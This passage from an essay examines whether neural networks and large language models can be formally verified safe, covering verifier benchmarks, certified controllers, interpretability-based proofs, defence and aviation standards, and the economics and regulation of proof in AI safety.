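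A cheaper experiment could test specifications by having two teams formalise the same safety requirements separately. An agent would then search for behaviour that one specification allows and the other forbids. If experts still found many serious disagreements after several rounds of correction, that would count against relying on either version. The experiment would miss anything that both teams forgot, such as the requirement that a database store its data.

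## Whether a trained neural network can be correct by construction

A gatekeeper checks an AI's proposals because nobody has proved anything about the AI itself. The check would be unnecessary if developers could derive a neural network the way Dijkstra derived programs. This seems feasible given Holtman's remark that a few lines of pseudocode describe most learning algorithms, so we can try the derivation on those lines.

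### What we can prove about the training code

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training starts with random weights w and improves them in small steps:

```
w := random numbers;
do steps remain →
    choose some examples;
    w := w − η × gradient
od
```

The *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the chosen examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size.

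We can prove that this program stops, stays within its memory and calculates the gradient correctly. The postcondition is harder to prove. Let R(w) mean that a network with weights w never proposes an action that could overheat the tank. By the assignment rule, the weakest precondition of one training step is R(w − η × gradient). In the division program, a line of algebra turned the substituted formula back into the invariant, but here nothing cancels. The new condition contains the whole network and the chosen examples, and after a million steps it contains a million sets of examples.

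The loss doesn't help much with a proof of correctness either. If the loss is w², its gradient is 2w, so one step from w = 1 with a learning rate of 1.1 takes w to −1.2 and raises the loss from 1 to 1.44. A smaller step would lower the loss, but a low loss describes only the training examples, and the proof has to cover every other input too. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that networks with similar training and performance may have quite different weights, so the training code doesn't determine which weights a proof would have to be about.

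The finished network is also a program. A single pass through it is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and a few other operations, each with an exact meaning. But it has no assertions between the steps. A programmer who writes r := r − y knows that r is the remainder so far. Nobody chose what the 512th number in the tenth layer should represent, and it may not represent any single thing. Without assertions, a proof has to follow the whole calculation from input to output.

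### Interval bounds on two neurons

Suppose training has produced a controller for the tank with two neurons. It takes the temperature T and proposes a change u:

```
h1 := max(0, 46 − T);
h2 := max(0, T − 46);
u  := h1 − h2
```

We want to prove the gatekeeper's condition, T + u ≤ 48, for every temperature from 43 to 49. With two neurons, we can see that u is always 46 − T, so the sum is 46. Nobody can see such a relationship in a network with millions of neurons, so a verifier needs a mechanical method.

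The simplest is *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each number with a range and calculates the range of each result. If T lies between 43 and 49, both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 3, so u lies between −3 and 3. The upper bound on T + u is 49 + 3 = 52, which is too high. The bound is valid but loose because it combines a temperature of 49 with a change of 3, although the controller proposes that change only at 43 degrees. Splitting the temperature range into smaller ranges fixes this.

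| T | h1 | h2 | u | Upper bound on T + u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 to 49 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | −3 to 3 | 52 |
| 43 to 45 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 48 |
| 45 to 47 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 48 |
| 47 to 49 | 0 | 1 to 3 | −3 to −1 | 48 |

The results for the three pieces together prove the condition. But cutting each input of a ten-input network in three would produce 59,049 pieces, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

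Stronger verifiers therefore split into cases by whether a neuron is on or off instead, and track formulas rather than ranges. Below 46 degrees h2 is zero, and above 46 degrees h1 is zero. In both cases u = 46 − T, so T cancels and the verifier gets exactly 46. Two cases are enough here, but n neurons that might be on or off can require 2ⁿ cases, so a good verifier works out the state of as many neurons as it can without splitting.

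Looseness also builds up over repeated steps. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a two-variable system that rotates and shrinks its state at every step. Input disturbances of size ε cannot push the state further than about 4.7ε from zero, but the interval bounds grow by about a fifth per step and pass 22,000ε after fifty steps.

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, which is a modest form of designing for proof. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results showing that a network suited to interval bounds can always imitate a given network, though the imitation would probably be exponentially large. In practice, such training tends to reduce accuracy. When Xie and Alanwar included a certificate in the training objective, one kind of small model stayed above 80 percent accuracy in every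 run, but another fell below 78 percent in two runs out of three.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Every year researchers run their verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

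The 94 percent success rate depends heavily on the choice of problems, so it doesn't mean the overall problem is nearly solved. Almost a third of the problems concern one sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights, while 18 concern the network with 138 million weights. A deliberately simple tool, entered as a baseline, settled 1,551 of the problems.

Many of the properties are also *local*. A typical one is that the network will give a particular photograph the same label if no pixel changes by more than 2 parts in 255. Proving this helps against an attacker who makes invisible changes to that photograph, but a different photograph of the same object needs a new proof. Properties of controllers can cover a much larger share of the possible inputs. One of the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks has only five inputs, so a verifier can check whole ranges of positions and speeds.

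The verifiers are large programs without the small trusted checker that proof assistants have. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step. Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the exact-arithmetic version.

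Language models are even harder to verify. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to show that GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, keeps the same most likely next token (a word or part of one) when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. They succeeded on 45 of 50 inputs when comparing the top 20 candidates, but on only 20 of 50 for the full vocabulary. Their bounds for the deeper layers are not proven, because they rely on a sampled estimate with a safety factor of two, though no attack they tried broke a result.

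The allowed changes were at most about 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token. The region therefore contains no text other than the original, and the result does not establish what GPT-2 does if the user changes one word. Checking every text individually is also impractical, because GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and so there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try them all. Proof becomes practical only if a finite description, such as an automaton, covers the inputs.

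### Controllers trained together with a proof

The bound on the two-neuron controller covers only one step. If T + u is at most 48 and the disturbance d adds 2, the tank could reach 50 degrees, and we proved nothing about the controller above 49. Cutting the range into one-degree pieces tightens the bound on T + u to between 45 and 47. Since d lies between −1 and 2, the next temperature is between 44 and 49. A tank that starts between 43 and 49 degrees therefore always stays in that range, and the controller needs no gatekeeper as long as the world model is right.

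The range from 43 to 49 is an invariant. Control engineers describe such a region with a *barrier function*, which here could be |T − 46| − 3. This function is zero or negative inside the region, and the proof shows that no step makes it positive. A *Lyapunov function* shows that a system settles, much as the bound in a loop proof shows that the loop stops. For the tank we can use the distance from 46 degrees, which falls whenever it is more than 2 because this controller always leaves the tank within 2 degrees of 46.

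For a robot with several joints, nobody can derive such a function directly from the equations, so engineers train a second network to serve as the certificate. They train the controller and the certificate together until the conditions hold at many sampled states. A verifier then searches for a state where the conditions fail. Engineers add any state it finds to the training data and repeat the process until the verifier proves that no such state exists.

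Training a network on a verifier's counterexamples is the closest that neural networks come to Dijkstra's method. The program and its proof are developed together, with training producing a candidate invariant and the verifier checking the proof obligations. But when Dijkstra's first loop for Euclid's algorithm failed, the failure showed which guard was missing. A counterexample only gives training one more point to fit, and the process is not guaranteed to finish.

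The networks are also tiny. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark on controller stability used a network with 275 weights and six inputs, and another on learned certificates used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 weights and up to six inputs. These sizes suit a machine whose state consists of a few positions and speeds. A certificate also needs equations for how the state changes, and engineers have no such equations for a conversation, so they can't train a certificate for one.

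### Proofs that use a network's mechanism

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. Success might supply the missing assertions. Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had about 8,000 weights and had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

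A computer can try all of the roughly 17 million sequences of four such numbers, but Gross and colleagues wanted a *compact proof*, which guarantees a minimum accuracy with much less calculation. They found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most. They also showed that, for this type of network, they only needed to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Shorter proofs relied more heavily on the details of the mechanism.

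| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the network ranks numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| About as short, with a cruder treatment of what remains unexplained | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof is a success, since it saves a factor of about four million and gives up less than five percentage points. The others show the method's limits. No explanation covers a network completely, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts cause the largest error they could. Suppose a hundred parts each add an error of 0.1 in a random direction. The total will usually be around 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. Errors that pass through several layers can multiply as well as add. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless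 errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they cancel out in practice.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use the method. It treats the method mainly as a way to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a better bound or a shorter proof. That may be its main use. A network that picks the largest of four numbers is far simpler than a language model, and even for that network the proof couldn't simplify the part that copies.

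Explanations of larger models also tend to rest on particular inputs. Other researchers had identified two parts of GPT-2 that pick out a repeated name in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues took 60 such sentences and tried to prove that each part would keep most of its attention on the same token if the numbers representing the input changed very slightly. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one part, but on only one sentence for the other. With changes four times as large, they couldn't prove it for either part on any sentence. An explanation that fits the examples can still help a person, but a proof needs a statement that holds for every input, with a limit on whatever it leaves out.

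### Networks built to be checked, and programs taken out of them

Another approach is to restrict the network before training so that whatever it learns is easy to check. Ordinary attention blends information from many items, and small errors grow as the input gets longer. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) built a layer that keeps only the best-scoring items, counts them, and passes on comparison results as yes-or-no values. After training, the layer amounts to a finite table, and two finite checks on its weights determine whether it is correct for inputs of every size.

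Mohsenvand trained such layers beside a frozen language model with 7 billion weights. The language model read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the layer determined whether one person was another's ancestor. Training used at most 16 statements, but with 1,000 statements the layer answered every question correctly, while the language model alone was right 44 percent of the time. The checks proved 23 trained layers correct for any number of statements, and Lean confirmed nine of these proofs. All the proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor and that the language model has read each sentence correctly.

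These layers are probably the best example so far of a trained component with a proof that covers every input size. Training found the rule, but people had already restricted the weights so that they could express only checkable rules. The problem also had an exact definition of a correct answer.

Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and discard the network after extracting its algorithm as ordinary code. Gross and colleagues mention that Michaud and others have automated this for very small recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time. The extracted program doesn't have to match the network exactly, because developers can prove it correct against the specification and use it instead. However, a program that finds the largest of four numbers is a single line that any programmer could have written. Extraction is useful when a network has found a short algorithm that people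 don't know. Much of what a language model does, such as judging whether a paragraph is clear, may have no short algorithm.

### Models that prove their own answers

The remaining substitute leaves the network as it is and requires a proof of each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained a model with 6.3 million weights to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the answer is 6. As a proof, the model also supplies two whole numbers, here −1 and 1, such that 12 × (−1) + 18 × 1 = 6. A verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide the left-hand side of the equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

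This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, however the model arrived at it. Training affects only how often the model produces a proof that the verifier accepts.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

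Even the best version fails to give the user a proved answer 4 percent of the time, though more than half of those unproved answers are right. The few lines that Dijkstra derived for Euclid's algorithm, by contrast, are right for every pair of positive numbers. Nobody needs a neural network to compute a greatest common divisor, but the same arrangement can be used for problems where finding an answer is hard and checking it is easy, as it is by agents that write Lean proofs.

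Somebody has to write a verifier for each task and prove that it rejects wrong answers. Developers now often use automatic checks as rewards when they train language models. This can make a model better at a task, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer left unchecked after training is correct.

### What developers can guarantee about a large model

Developers can guarantee more about the software around the model than about the model itself. A component that restricts an agent to writing in one folder has a short specification, and developers can prove that the component meets it without reasoning about the model's weights. But the agent can still put a harmful file in that folder, and somebody may later run it.

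An individual output can be guaranteed correct if a program can check whether it is right, as with a proof in Lean, code with a formal specification, or a proposed temperature change for the tank. The program rejects wrong outputs, so if the model fails, the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. No such program exists for medical advice or a meeting summary, and approval by a second language model doesn't prove the summary right.

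Developers can guarantee very little about the model itself. A proof can cover a small controller's whole operating range, or an image classifier's behaviour on inputs close to a particular image. None of these methods comes close to proving that a large language model will behave safely on every prompt, and a faster verifier would still need a formal definition of safe behaviour. In that sense, a model trained in the usual way isn't correct by construction, and better proof-writing agents won't change that.

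Developers can still move some of the work out of the model and into parts they can prove correct. Mohsenvand tested this on a set of short family stories. When the layer received the relationships in each story directly, it correctly answered every question about stories with five to ten relations. When the language model had to read the relationships from the text, the combined system was right on 65 percent of the test stories, compared with 33 percent for the language model alone.

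## Whether anyone will require or pay for proof

Even where proof is possible, someone has to want it enough to pay for it, and that demand explains much of where industry used formal methods. Lecomte and colleagues sort ClearSy's projects by why customers commissioned them. Smart-card makers needed formal models to get security certificates, transport operators in Paris and New York asked for proofs, and railway companies wanted a data checker that saved them months of work.

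Good results alone did not create demand. Jones and Thomas recall that the US National Security Agency found no faults in Tokeneer, the entry system it had commissioned from Praxis, and said the team's productivity was the highest it had ever seen. Yet the project led to no sales of the SPARK tools and no further work from the agency. Some buyers saw strong evidence as a danger. Before Britain's air-traffic service ordered iFACTS, someone at a meeting objected that if the regulator received formal proofs once, it might always ask for them.

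A supplier that has to pay for its own mistakes has another reason to be precise. When Praxis bid for CDIS, a contract worth more than its annual turnover, it first wrote a formal specification and sent the customer over a hundred requests for clarification. It then felt able to promise to repair any major fault for free for five years, because both sides could tell an error from a change of mind. But this is a stronger reason to write a specification than to prove that the code meets it.

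### A British standard that required proof

The British Ministry of Defence tried to require formal methods. In April 1989, a minister said that consultation would settle how far Defence Standard 00-55, the ministry's planned rules for safety-critical software, made them mandatory (Hansard, 1989). According to another answer that month, the ministry normally used international standards but had found no adequate one (Hansard, 1989).

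The UK Ministry of Defence's draft standard of May 1989 required suppliers to formally specify and verify all safety-critical software. Several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, and suppliers claimed that existing technology could not support such extensive use of formal methods. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the standard as a forum for the fears and aspirations of Britain's safety engineers. The ministry still issued it in 1991 as an interim standard, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment*. It also applied to development and testing tools if a hazard analysis showed that they were safety-critical, so it covered part of the trusted base.

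The first project completed under these rules was probably SHOLIS, which warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the limits for a helicopter to take off or land. *The Value of Verification*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, reports that about 150 proofs concerning the Z specification and design filled 500 pages. The code had about 27,000 lines of Ada, excluding comments and annotations, and produced some 9,000 proof obligations. Tools automatically proved about three quarters of the obligations for correctness, and engineers guided the proofs of nearly all the rest. The Z proofs found faults substantially more efficiently than the most efficient phase of testing.

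Most of these researchers worked for Praxis, which wrote the software, but the project does show that a supplier could meet the standard. However, the project needed unusual staff, because all four proof engineers had worked with formal methods for several years. They had planned to write the proof annotations along with the code, as Dijkstra would have wanted, but the code had to go to the test team, and they added many of the annotations afterwards. So a standard could make a company produce proofs without making it derive its programs.

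The 1997 edition kept the requirement and included examples from SHOLIS. In January 2005 the ministry changed its approach in a companion standard, 00-56. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) explains that suppliers now had to argue in a safety case that their system was safe, but could choose the evidence. This flexibility helped especially with off-the-shelf components, because a ministry has much less power over an existing commercial product than over how a contractor writes new software.

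The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete that April. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that repeated attempts to provide replacement guidance on software failed, and that the old document remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry therefore brought it back, but the new edition recommended civil standards instead of setting its own rules for proof. The old requirement probably disappeared because it no longer suited how the ministry bought software. Neither Hamilton nor Jolliffe suggests that the proofs had failed.

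Jones and Thomas think Harlan Mills, who developed Cleanroom, may have had the best approach to standards. At one time his division of IBM asked programmers to explain why each loop would do what it was meant to do. It gave them an example but let them write the explanation in any style.

### Standards that recommend or accept proof

| Standard | Status of formal methods | What followed |
|---|---|---|
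| Defence Standard 00-55 (1991 and 1997) | Required for safety-critical software | SHOLIS, then withdrawal in 2005 |
| EN 50128 (railways) | Highly recommended at the two highest safety levels | Certifiers accept B, but many suppliers use other methods |
| IEC 61508 (industrial control) | Recommended at the highest safety level | Companies blocked attempts to require them |
| DO-333 (aviation) | Accepted in place of some tests | Limited use |
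| Common Criteria (security) | Required at levels 6 and 7 | Certificates for smart cards and a few very simple devices |

Under EN 50128, a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to justify the alternative. This puts some pressure on developers, but a company can comply without proving anything. The standard also didn't prompt the B method's best-known success, Paris Métro Line 14. The line opened in 1998, before the standard's first edition appeared in 2001, and its operator, RATP, had asked for B.

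IEC 61508 sets a target that testing can hardly confirm. For the most critical continuous functions, it allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this target, engineers would have to run a thousand copies of it for 34 years without a failure. Yet the standard only recommends formal methods, and Jones and Thomas report that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory. A proof couldn't establish the failure rate either, since it wouldn't cover worn hardware or a mistaken specification.

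DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets a developer replace some tests with proofs. The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and must still run some tests on the aircraft's actual computer. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380 before DO-333 was published. Lecomte and colleagues found that formal methods had spread less outside railways than one might have expected from the newer standards.

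The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, come closest to the old 00-55. But the buyer or the manufacturer chooses the level, and even level 7, the highest, requires formal reasoning about the design rather than a proof about the source code. Products at that level tend to be simple, such as data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The scheme has also become less demanding, requiring formal methods from level 5+ in version 2.3 but only from level 6+ in version 3.1.

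### The case for paying, and the competitors who won't

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* compares advanced AI with aircraft and nuclear plants, and argues that developers should have to show that a system is safe if its risk is above some level. In economic terms, if a guarantee cost £1 billion and lowered the chance of a £10 trillion disaster by one in a thousand, the expected saving would be £10 billion, ten times the cost.

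That saving is real only if the world model includes whatever would have caused the disaster. The developer's calculation also differs from society's. If the company could lose at most £100 billion, its expected saving is £100 million, a tenth of what it would pay. Companies will therefore probably buy too little safety unless a law or a customer requires more. Aviation is an awkward precedent for requiring proof, though, because it has very strict safety targets and accepts proof as one way of meeting some of them, but doesn't require it.

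Competition makes the problem worse. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. A company that used only verified software would then lose customers to one that didn't. Restricting AI to giving advice wouldn't help for long, because any user could run the adviser in a loop and have a robot carry out its suggestions.

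This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to replace neural networks with proved code. It is a weaker objection to a gatekeeper, since the AI behind the gatekeeper can be as capable as any competitor's. But a gatekeeper still puts its user at some disadvantage. The one for the chemical tank rejects some actions that would usually be safe, so a rival without a gatekeeper could heat its tank faster.

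Supporters reply that companies can share the expense, because one world model and one specification can serve many AI systems. If a model of an electricity grid costs £50 million, a single company might refuse to pay, but fifty companies would pay only £1 million each. Each would rather wait for the others to pay, which is a good reason for public funding. ARIA makes the tools it funds open source or permissively licensed by default.

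Sharing a model doesn't reduce the output each company loses when its gatekeeper rejects a safe action. If a company loses 2 percent of its production this way, it loses 2 percent however many others use the same model. Verified software isn't always slower, as Amazon's authorization engine showed, but a gatekeeper has to be cautious wherever its world model is uncertain.

Rivals might accept the loss if all of them had to bear it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that proofs could help here, because companies or countries that distrust each other can check them independently. For example, a developer might prove that a computing cluster had not exceeded an agreed amount of computation during training, without revealing what was being trained. Evaluations are harder to share, since outsiders may need to see sensitive data before they believe the result.

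However, a proof can show that parties are keeping an agreement only after someone has negotiated it, and by May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme thesis also points out that a proof is of little use unless other parties are willing to act on it. A regulator, for instance, has to be confident that the proof applies to the system actually in use.

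### What AI laws and proposals ask for in 2026

None of the main laws and proposals requires developers to prove that an AI model is safe. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most powerful models must also run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models itself, restricting their sale, and fining developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

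In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, undergo outside testing and host evaluators, and would let governments block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei's support for the waiting period shows that a company leader can back a rule that slows everyone down, but he doesn't propose that companies use the time to prove anything.

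The British government's plan is less detailed. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators could count a machine-checked proof as an independent check, but Burnham didn't ask for one.

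Legislators could hardly demand more for the models themselves, since nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, but they could ask for proofs about smaller parts, such as the software that confines an agent or protects a model's weights. Regulators could also follow aviation and accept proof in place of some tests. Few companies chose that option when proof was expensive. More might now that agents write proofs, because a company would choose proof whenever it cost less than the tests it replaced.

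### Whether cyberattacks create a new market

Security gives buyers a much stronger reason to want proof now than in the early 1990s, when they mainly feared accidental faults. The British military noticed this change before the recent advances in AI. In MAA (2015), a notice proposing changes to airworthiness rules, the Military Aviation Authority warned that increasingly connected aircraft were more exposed to cyber threats. It noted that the civil standards DO-178 and DO-254 did not explicitly cover security, whereas the revived 00-55 did.

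AI has made the threat more urgent. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals cites a Claude model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. A later model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Defenders have to protect every entry point because an attacker needs only one chain of flaws that works.

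ARIA is offering £20 million for verified security components. It plans to fund three to six teams, at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, plus an independent red team. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to write and verify a component. The red team can watch the whole process, and then has a week to break the component. The last week is for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. This is a better test than a developer's own report, because the attackers can look for gaps in the specification as well as bugs in the code. In November ARIA had not yet announced the first winners.

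In the call, ARIA also estimates that solving this part of cybersecurity would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. It starts from a worldwide cost of several trillion and attributes 30 to 40 percent of that to attacks that rely on neither deception (such as phishing) nor compromised suppliers. The result is a rough estimate of the damage, not of what buyers will pay. The percentage comes from industry reports that mainly count break-ins, and the share of break-ins may not match the share of losses. Even if the two match, most of the cost comes from attacks that proofs about code wouldn't stop.

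ARIA is paying for verified components in the hope that demand will follow. It calls adoption by users such as infrastructure operators the ultimate test of its success, and will help teams find customers. Elsewhere, most of the money has come from technology companies. Amazon paid to verify its own services, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for proofs about open-source libraries and Signal, partly to show what their AI can do. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, Dalrymple said he expected AI companies to want problems such as verifying a firewall to train their next models on. That would produce more verified software, but the companies might choose problems that are useful for training over the systems that most need protection.

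The need for verified software is therefore greater than in the 1990s, but there is still little sign that ordinary buyers insist on it. Many may decide that using AI to find and patch bugs is good enough. Contracts would be better evidence of demand than more demonstrations. A company selling a verified firewall has the kind of precise specification that let Praxis promise free repairs on CDIS, so it could offer a similar warranty. If hospitals and power companies paid extra for that warranty, or refused to buy a firewall without one, they would be doing for security software what RATP did for Line 14's.
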